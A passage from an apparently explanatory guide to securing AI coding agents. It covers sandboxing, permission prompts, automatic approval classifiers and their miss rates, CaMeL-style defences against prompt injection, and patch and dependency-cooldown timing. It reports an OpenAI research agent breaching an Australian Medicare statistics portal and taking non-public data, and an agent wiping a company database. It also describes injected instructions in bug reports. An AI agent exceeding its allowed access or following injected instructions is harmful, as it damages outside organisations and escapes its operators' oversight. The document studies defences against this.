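Prasakis argues that a sandbox should protect outsiders, as well as the user's machine, from the agent. An agent can harm organisations that never chose to use it. On 19 June 2026, for example, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent obtained non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or deleted anything.

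According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of old test and training runs. It first told the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it.

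The consequences were much larger than the direct damage. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The prime minister said an inquiry would consider whether the company could face criminal charges, Broadband Breakfast reported in *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's later *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timeliness and method of disclosure "inadequate" and recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines.

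A company that estimated L from the stolen data alone would have set it far too low. L also depends on how soon someone notices a failure, because until then nobody can stop the agent or warn the people affected. Seven weeks before OpenAI's email, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) had advised organisations to log their agents' actions, set alerts for unauthorised behaviour and keep a way to halt an agent. The company with the coding agent should store its logs outside the microVM, where the agent can't alter them, and name someone to respond to the alerts.

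### What isolation costs

Many developers run agents without a sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents, and 38.2% were using a sandbox. Just over half had never used one. Most of those had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the protection wasn't worth the effort. The respondents came from one researcher's professional and university contacts, and a third worked in security, so use may be lower among other developers.

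Of the 33 people who had used a sandbox, eight had trouble with network connections, eight with setting up their tools and logins again, and seven with sharing files. Prasakis then checked five sandboxes for 23 features that address such problems, such as pasting an image or keeping installed software after a restart. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each had 19, and the other three had 12. Prasakis built SideKernel and chose the tests, which check only whether a feature exists, not whether it is easy to use or how well the sandbox isolates the agent.

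Security features can add set-up work. Warski (2026) explains in *Docker Sandboxes (sbx) vs Sandcat* that a proxy must decrypt the agent's traffic to insert a credential, so the sandbox needs special certificates to accept the decryption. Built-in sandboxes save some of this work, and Cornelißen reports that Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had one by October 2026.

If isolation costs $400 of an engineer's time per task, the benefit B falls from $1,000 to $600, and the limit on q falls from 5% to 3%, which is still 30 times the limit without a sandbox. For an agent that only corrects spelling in a public manual, the same $400 would probably be wasted.

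Some tasks need access that the sandbox is meant to prevent. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a set-up that normally runs the agent in a virtual machine but uses a container when the agent needs the graphics processor. Its designers consider the container a weaker boundary, but use it because sharing the graphics processor with a virtual machine was too much trouble. Similarly, a login bug may appear only with real accounts. A company can try to reproduce it with invented accounts first and, if that fails, give the agent read-only access to a few real ones for that task.

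Settings can also fail without anyone noticing. AppArmor is a Linux system that places extra restrictions on programs. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that if a user asks Docker to apply an AppArmor profile to a gVisor sandbox, gVisor discards the profile without warning. The user believes the restrictions are in force, and ordinary work won't reveal the mistake, because an agent that behaves well doesn't attempt anything the profile would block. The company can check by running a short script inside the sandbox after every update. The script should try to read a file outside the permitted folder, contact an unlisted address and exceed the memory limit, and all three attempts should fail.

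## Who should approve an agent's actions?

A sandbox limits what the coding agent can reach, but many of the actions the sandbox allows are harmful only in some circumstances. For example, installing a package may be a normal part of the task or a serious mistake. The company therefore needs an approver to decide whether each such action should run. The approver can be a person, a fixed rule in ordinary software, or another AI model.

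Like any other check, an approver has a miss rate, the share of unsafe actions it allows, and a false alarm rate, the share of safe actions it blocks. An approver that blocks every action has a miss rate of zero, so each rate means little without the other.

### What people do with permission prompts

A permission prompt asks a person to allow or deny an action before it runs. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command, on a single line. If the command runs a script, the person sees the script's name but not what it does.

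Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, so they do push back on some requests, though perhaps because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger.

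What users do to avoid prompts is better evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had let every action through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

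Users who stop approving each action may still be supervising the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

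Interrupting an agent suits mistakes that develop over several minutes, such as rewriting the wrong part of the program. It would not have stopped the agent that wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Most interruptions had little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and 17% came from users who found it slow or excessive.

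### The study with 1,053 testers

To compare people with its automatic reviewer, called auto mode, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

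Of the 1,053 commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' decisions to auto mode's would have stopped only six more commands. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

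The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. An engineer working near a live customer database would probably read more carefully, though months of clicking through prompts might have weakened that care. The published results also don't include a false alarm rate for this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked 89% of all commands, safe or dangerous, would have got the same score.

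Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It says that business customers using auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

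An independent experiment suggests that people can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying $12 travel insurance. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far. They read only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were ones to question, whereas Anthropic's testers had to notice a single dangerous command among many routine ones.

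In a second group, a model reviewed each action first and sent doubtful ones to the participant. It sent all seven excessive actions, and participants approved 46% of them. Participants may have wanted some of these actions, since 84% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. A person has the right to extend the task this way, but a model can only guess whether they want to.

### Better prompts

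A permission request can be accurate and still omit information the user needs to judge it. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent builds the report from raw invoice rows. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor, an approved recipient. To see the problem, the user needs to know how the agent made the file.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four prompt designs on 80 volunteers, 20 per design. Each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

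| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

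Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best design, volunteers who had only 12 decisions to make approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. It also took them twice as long as the short description, so it is practical for a company to use for a few important actions but not for hundreds a day.

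### What a fixed rule can guarantee

With a fixed rule, ordinary software compares each tool call (the agent's request to run a command, change a file or use a service) with a list, then allows it, denies it or asks a person. For example, a company can deny `npm publish`, the command that releases a JavaScript package. The denial holds whatever the model has read or concluded, as long as every action goes through the check and the rule recognises the command. Such a rule catches every action it covers, however many requests it checks.

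Many of the rules developers want are too vague for software to enforce. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 public files in which developers give Claude Code standing instructions. Only about 4–16% of the security rules in these files had a matching built-in control, depending on how closely the control had to match. There is a control for "Never run npm publish", but not for "Never put customer secrets in logs", because the software would need to know what counts as a secret. The files don't show which instructions are enforced, so a developer can easily mistake a request to the model for a guarantee. Teams could write their own checks for some of the other rules, so the share that software could enforce is higher than 16%.

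Users are also reluctant to decide in advance. A third group in Yan's simulated day set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still faced most of the decisions as prompts. This group blocked 97 of 245 excessive actions (40%), the lowest share of the three groups.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) offer a likely reason in *Let the Agent Do It?*. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that permission decisions depend on the action's scope and risk, whether it fits the task, and where the agent is running. People often don't know these things when they write a rule. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue. If a tool turns ten hurried approvals into "always allow", it creates a permanent rule the user didn't deliberately choose.

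### Rules that track where data came from

Whether a tool call is safe can depend on where its details came from. An email to an address that the engineer typed is probably fine, but an address taken from a stranger's bug report is suspicious. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps track of this. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

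1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request but no outside material. It writes the whole plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When the plan needs information from an outside document, a "quarantined" model extracts it. This model can't use any tools.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
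4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to summarise a new bug report and post the summary in the team's chat channel. The plan has three steps: read the report, summarise it and post the summary. If the report contains an instruction to email the company's deployment key to someone, that instruction might distort the summary, but it can't add an email to the plan because the model that wrote the plan never saw the report. A policy can also require the channel's name to come from the engineer rather than the report.

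*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Outside text may affect which branch of the plan runs, but it can't create a new one. The guarantee depends on the interpreter tracking sources correctly, not on a model recognising an attack. It doesn't ensure that the summary is accurate or that the plan is what the engineer wanted.

The drawback is that the agent can't change its plan in response to what it reads. To fix the failing login test, it has to run the test, read the error, open the relevant file and work out a repair. A plan can include branches for predictable errors, but debugging often turns up problems the plan doesn't cover.

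*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reported that CaMeL performed tasks about as well as other agents on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues later got a less favorable result when they ran CaMeL and their own extension of it on 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. CaMeL completed 49. Both systems blocked 17 of the tasks, and another 22 failed under both because the plan didn't accomplish the task. The planner was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one would probably fail less often.

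Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, with several agents working together. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data.

On a version of AgentDojo with prompt injections, CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, and an extension for teams of agents cut it to 0.0%. Most of the improvement was in older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. For a company with a current model, the measured gain in security is therefore small compared with the reduction in completed work. The stronger argument for CaMeL is that its guarantee also covers attacks nobody has thought of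 yet, which a benchmark of prepared attacks can't measure.

Software can also check a whole plan before the agent takes the first step. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, uses a model checker to search the plan for a path that breaks a rule about the order of steps, such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network". If the checker finds such a path, the planner receives it and tries to repair the plan.

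In *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) argues that agents should act only after software has proved that their plan obeys the rules. Meijer thinks rejecting a safe plan does little harm because the model can quickly write another. In Meijer's example, a customer persuaded a car dealer's chatbot to sell a car for $1, which a rule setting a minimum price would have prevented. Meijer acknowledges that somebody first has to write the business rules in formal logic. This is easy for a minimum price and much harder for "leave unrelated code alone". Writing more plans won't help if the rules can't express what makes a plan safe.

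### How auto mode decides

In their summary of *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 permission designs, Salerno and colleagues note that commercial agents often make users choose between approving many actions by hand and letting a model decide with little transparency. A model can apply rules too vague for ordinary software, but it may apply them wrongly.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such reviewer. Fixed rules come first and allow the agent to read files and edit those inside the project, where version control can undo a mistake. Most other actions go to a two-stage classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them. The first stage is a fast filter that answers yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the action and may clear it.

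The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read, so neither can mislead it. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

Anthropic measured the false alarm rate on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and the miss rate on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far.

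| | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems.

A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases means nine misses, which is too few for a precise estimate. A true miss rate p is consistent with nine misses if the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of p, where a standard error is the typical size of the variation due to chance:

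|9/52 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/52).

This holds for every p from about 9% to 30%. The false alarm rate is much more certain, at roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, because it comes from 10,000 actions.

The 52 cases may also be unrepresentative. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. A reviewing model may also find those harder to notice, especially if it is similar to the agent's model and shares its blind spots.

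Anthropic has since published more results. Apollo Research, a safety company, tested the classifier on synthetic cases designed to expose its weaknesses, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that auto mode helped, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

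Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves. If they switched to manual approval for riskier work, as Anthropic advises, the manually approved sessions could have had more harm even if manual review was just as good at preventing it.

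### What happens over 100,000 actions

Suppose the company's coding agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. With a miss rate of 17%, auto mode blocks 83 of the dangerous actions and lets 17 through. It also blocks 0.4% of the 99,900 safe actions, or about 400. Only 83 of its 483 blocks, about one in six, are correct, because safe actions are so much more common that even a 0.4% error rate on them produces most of the blocks.

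| | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 93 | 7 | 8,492 |
| Both stages | 83 | 17 | 400 |

The second stage removes about 8,100 false alarms but lets through about ten more dangerous actions. If the company used the fast filter alone and sent every alarm to an engineer, only about one prompt in 92 would concern a dangerous action. The engineer would soon be in the same position as Anthropic's testers and might approve most of those ten dangerous actions anyway. With both stages, a false alarm usually just makes the agent try another approach, without asking anyone.

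The estimate of 17 misses is uncertain. A miss rate between 9% and 30% would mean 9 to 30 misses per 100 dangerous actions. The company's agent may also attempt more or fewer than 100, which would change the number of misses proportionally.

To compare this with the limit B/L, suppose each task takes 50 actions, so the agent completes 2,000 tasks, and each miss spoils a different task. The chance of failure per task is then 17 in 2,000, or 0.85%, compared with 5% if nothing blocked the dangerous actions. That is still above the 0.1% limit for the agent that could lose the company $1,000,000, but well below the 5% limit that applies when isolation cuts the loss to $20,000.

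### Which approver suits which action?

People are the slowest approvers, so the company should save their attention for actions that it can't undo. Anthropic used Claude's classifications of about a million actions to estimate that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, 100,000 actions would include 800 irreversible ones. Reviewing just those with the best prompt design, at 33 seconds each, would take about seven hours, whereas reviewing all 100,000 with the short description, at 16 seconds each, would take about 450 hours and probably catch less.

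For the coding agent, this suggests the following division of work:

| Action | Approver |
|---|---|
| Reading and editing files in its own copy of the repository | A fixed rule that allows it |
| Publishing a package or changing its own permissions | A fixed rule that denies it |
| Sorting strangers' bug reports by a set procedure | A plan fixed in advance, with CaMeL's checks on where data came from |
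| Other commands, such as installing a new package or deleting a branch | A model, which hands over to a person after repeated blocks |
| Changing a live system, emailing a customer or merging code | A person, after the rules and the model have checked it |

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, describes some companies that already divide the work in much this way. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use auto mode but forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. One engineer at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

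The case for a person in the last row of the table rests partly on judgement, because none of the studies above measured an engineer who spends ten minutes on one change, checks that a backup exists and asks a colleague. Such an engineer probably catches much more than a tester clicking through prompts, and also has information that the model lacks, such as whether a customer is expecting the email.

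The company can test whether its engineers catch dangerous requests. With their agreement, it can occasionally show them one in a prompt, as Anthropic's vendor did, without connecting the prompt to anything real. If the engineers approve most of these requests, the company should treat those actions as unreviewed. Even if they catch 20 out of 20, their miss rate could be as high as 14%.

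## When is it riskier to wait than to deploy?

An engineer who spends a week checking a new version of the decompression library keeps running the old one in the meantime. If attackers know about a flaw in the old version, running it for another week may be more dangerous than any problem the check could find. But an engineer who installs every release within minutes will eventually install a faulty or malicious one.

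### A model of delay

Let p be the chance that an update is bad, and T the average number of days before other people discover a bad update. Let h be the daily chance of harm from staying on the old version. L1 is the loss from installing a bad update, and L2 is the loss if staying on the old version leads to harm.

Suppose others are equally likely to discover a bad update at any moment. The chance that it is still undiscovered after d days is then e^(−d/T), so a user who waits d days has an expected loss of about

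p L1 e^(−d/T) + h L2 d.

The first term shrinks with waiting and the second grows. The total is lowest when one falls exactly as fast as the other rises, which gives a best delay of

d = T ln(p L1 / (h L2 T)).

If the result is negative, the user should install at once. The table uses p = 0.0001, T = 2 days and equal losses as illustrative values.

| Daily chance of harm from waiting, h | Best delay |
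|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 7.8 days |
| 0.00001 | 3.2 days |
| 0.00005 or more | None |

The first row might describe a photo viewer that opens only its owner's pictures. Waiting about eight days cuts the expected loss from 100 millionths of L1 to about 10 millionths. A backup service that accepts files from strangers might have an h of 0.001 once attackers know of a flaw. For that service, waiting a week would reduce the expected loss by about 97 millionths of a loss but also add 7,000 millionths.

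Rough guesses are often good enough because the formula for the best delay uses a logarithm. If the true p is twice the estimate, the best delay grows by only 1.4 days. A sandbox that cuts L2 to a tenth allows another 4.6 days for checking.

The model treats the daily risk h as constant, but h can jump when someone publishes a flaw or a working attack. It also doesn't account for faults that take far longer than average to surface. Finally, it assumes that other people install first. If everyone waits eight days, nobody's computer crashes in that time, so people learn only what automated scanners find.

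System administrators faced this problem long before AI. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) presents a similar model and looks for real values to put into it. Of the 112 security patches it examines from 1999 to 2001, vendors had revised or withdrawn 20 (18%). The median time before anyone announced a problem was 17.5 days, but the average was 64, because a few faults stayed hidden for months. If problems were discovered at a constant rate, as the model assumes, an average of 64 days would mean a median of about 44. The typical problem was therefore announced sooner than the model predicts, and the slowest ones later.

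Beattie and colleagues suggested patching 10 or 30 days after release, when new discoveries slowed. They joked in a footnote that the advice would work much less well if everyone followed it. Their failure rate is too old to use for today's patches, but it shows that p can be far higher for ordinary faulty patches than for malicious ones. Ordinary faults usually cause less loss, though. If a faulty patch causes 1% as much loss as a break-in, then even with p = 0.18 and T = 64, waiting is better only when the daily chance of a break-in is below about 1 in 36,000.

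### Waiting before installing new packages

A dependency cooldown is a rule that a project won't install a package version until it has been public for a set time. William Woodruff gave the practice its name in November 2025, according to Willison (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*. The case for it is that other people find most malicious versions quickly. AWS's *Secure your npm and pip package updates in Amazon Linux* lists how long five recent ones were available:

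| Attack | Time available |
|---|---|
| TanStack, May 2026 | 30 minutes |
| Bitwarden CLI, April 2026 | 93 minutes |
| axios, March 2026 | 2–3 hours |
| Nx, August 2025 | 4–5 hours |
| node-ipc, May 2026 | Less than 24 hours |

Waiting one day is a crude rule, but it would have avoided all five, including the TanStack packages, which a check of origin missed because their provenance was valid. The exposure is common. AWS cites a finding by the monitoring company Datadog that 54% of JavaScript applications install at least one package within a day of its release.

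AWS recommends waiting one day, while many projects wait seven. Judging by the model, they disagree mainly about T. With the other values from the table's first row, the best delay is about 31 hours if T is five hours and nearly eight days if T is two days.

The five attacks probably understate T, because they hit popular packages that many people watch. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a review in which two of ten attacks lasted at least a week. If T were two days and attacks were discovered at a constant rate, only about 3% would last that long. The xz backdoor took five weeks to find. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI, the main store of Python packages, from March 2021 to November 2024. It was downloaded 37,100 times.

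A cooldown does almost nothing about accidental flaws, because they typically take years to become public, longer than any company will wait. In npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, the median time from the release of a vulnerable version to publication of the vulnerability is about 71 months, according to *Original Sin of npm* (2026).

Cooldowns also won't stop an attacker who plans for them. Datadog Security Labs warns that as more projects wait, attackers may program their malware to stay inactive until the waiting period is over. Scanners could still find the hidden code during that period, but there would be no stolen passwords to alert anyone.

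Cooldowns have spread anyway. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, had tried its cooldown setting by the end of April 2026. Most chose seven days, and few had worked out the number themselves. Of 75 adoptions motivated purely by security, 43 were prompted by a warning from an automated checker. In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day wait the default (Willison, 2026).

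*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait use everyone else as unpaid testers. It proposes an upload queue instead, where the package store holds each new release for a few days while scanners and volunteers examine it and the maintainers get a notice that a release is coming. Debian already makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its "testing" version. A queue would also protect someone who installs a single package by hand and forgets the cooldown.

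The objection holds for crashes, because someone has to experience them before anyone knows about them, but it is weaker for malware. Security companies scan new packages within hours, whether or not anyone has installed them, so they would still catch many attacks if everyone waited a few days. The company with the coding agent can build its own small queue. Its agent can install packages only from the company's store, so one setting there applies to every task.

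Urgent fixes need an exception to the waiting period, and the exception should name the exact version that fixes the flaw. AWS offers two scripts that find packages with known vulnerabilities and update them immediately. The Python script installs the specific version that contains the fix. The JavaScript script installs the newest version, which could be a malicious one published ten minutes ago.

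### What staged release would have changed at CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its Falcon program on Windows computers. Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel, so when it crashed, the whole computer crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. Airlines and hospitals were among those affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand.

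CrowdStrike's root-cause report of August 2024 describes a mistake much like the one in `room`. The new file used 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20, so Falcon read past the end of its memory when it looked for the 21st. Earlier tests hadn't caught the mismatch because they accepted any value in that position. A separate bug in the automated check on new files let this one through.

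Customers could already delay new versions of the Falcon program itself, but not the files containing instructions for spotting new kinds of attack. Those files went to everyone at once because a computer without the latest instructions may miss an attack that is already under way.

In a staged release, the publisher sends an update to a small share of machines, watches for problems, and then sends it to more. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected machines and stopped when those failed, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staging would have delayed the update for the rest by perhaps an hour.

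The model supports waiting that hour even under heavy attack, because a crash at start-up is obvious almost immediately. With h at 0.001, the best delay is about 53 minutes if T is one hour, but zero if T is two days. Whether to wait therefore depends as much on how quickly a fault would appear as on how urgent the update is.

Staging also partly answers the free-rider complaint, because the publisher chooses who receives a release first and can start with its own computers and willing customers. After the crash, CrowdStrike said it would release such files in stages and give customers more control over when they received them.

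### The rush to patch flaws found by AI

AI has raised the number of known flaws much faster than people can fix them. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source flaws that its Claude models find. On 2 November 2026 they stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
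| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The rows are not a simple sequence, because 3,225 of the reports went directly to maintainers without an outside review. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 vulnerabilities reported and 97 patched as of 22 May. Since then, the number reported but not patched has grown from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At the average pace since May, a little over three patches a day, clearing that backlog would take nearly four years.

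That somewhat overstates the work. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the firms confirmed 94% of reviewed findings, including duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from OSS Scanner, a newer Anthropic service. Kovacs's *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (2026) says the service sends reports that no person has reviewed to projects that ask for them. Maintainers spend time checking those reports too, including the ones they reject.

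VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, tracked 442 published vulnerability records that came from Anthropic's work and found only two flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. Exploitation can go unnoticed, and many of these records are only months old. Still, if the true share is close to that, a typical one of these flaws poses little daily risk, and an organisation that rushes to install every fix risks bad patches for little benefit.

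The difficulty is to pick out the few that matter. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued a directive on 10 June that tells federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws fast and put off low-risk ones. As CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out, the deadline depends on four yes-or-no questions:

- Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to exploit?
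- Can people reach the system from the public internet?
- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- Would a successful attack give full control of the system?

The first three questions are ways of estimating h, and the last is part of L2. According to the security company Tenable, a listed flaw that gives an attacker full control has a three-day deadline, even on a system the public can't reach. None of the questions concerns p, the chance that the patch is bad, so an agency has to do its own testing within those three days.

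Many organisations are far slower than that. According to a Verizon report cited by CISA officials in a CyberScoop article, organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the list in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix was 43 days.

The time before a flaw becomes public is shrinking. From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days to fix a serious flaw before publishing it, and 45 days for other flaws, instead of 90 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). It will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch appears, rather than 45. An organisation that needs 43 days to install the patch would then spend 13 days exposed to attackers who can read how the flaw works.

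Anthropic's reason is that if one model can find a flaw, another probably can too, so keeping the flaw secret for a long time protects users less than it used to. The company doesn't say how often this happens, but the overlap Groß found between two very different tools makes the claim plausible. The new deadline could still backfire for a project run by a single overworked volunteer. If no patch is ready after 30 days, publication raises h for every user before any of them has a fix to install. Anthropic says it will supply a patch or workaround with its reports where possible, and will agree on a later date with vendors whose software is hard to update.

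Some security engineers want to avoid the race to patch bugs altogether. After Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in one month, *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from the formal verification firm Galois, argued for formal proof instead. Proofs are getting easier to produce, but *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* expects large programs to remain impractical to prove without a major new effort, so most of them will need patches for years.

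### Did patching cause the November 2026 outages?

In one week of November 2026, failures hit several large organisations, and many people suspected AI or the rush to patch. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the causes that the organisations gave:

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer |
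| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected its hardware systems |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled routine maintenance |

The NSA's outage was the only one that an official linked to patching flaws that AI had helped find. In October, researchers had revealed serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after the PHP patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. Microsoft said AI and agents didn't cause its outage, and the government said it had no sign that the outages were connected.

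Other explanations fit the rest at least as well. In *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, Whittaker (2026) blames decades of underinvestment and neglected maintenance. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials say that pressure to fix flaws quickly can raise the risk of downtime if people are careless.

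Even the NSA case doesn't show that the agency patched too soon. The failed patch took an internal network offline, but a break-in could have exposed the classified messages it carried. Judging the decision would require knowing how many other systems took the PHP patch without trouble, which nobody reports. A failure to restart also shows up within minutes, so patching and restarting one spare machine first might have revealed the problem with little delay.

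Microsoft's failure is harder to guard against. Its fix had been in place since the summer but caused no disaster until November. Neither a seven-day wait nor a staged release with a day of monitoring for each group of machines would have caught the defect. Being able to undo a change quickly, which reduces L1, protects a company from such faults better than a longer wait does.

### Code that nobody has had time to review

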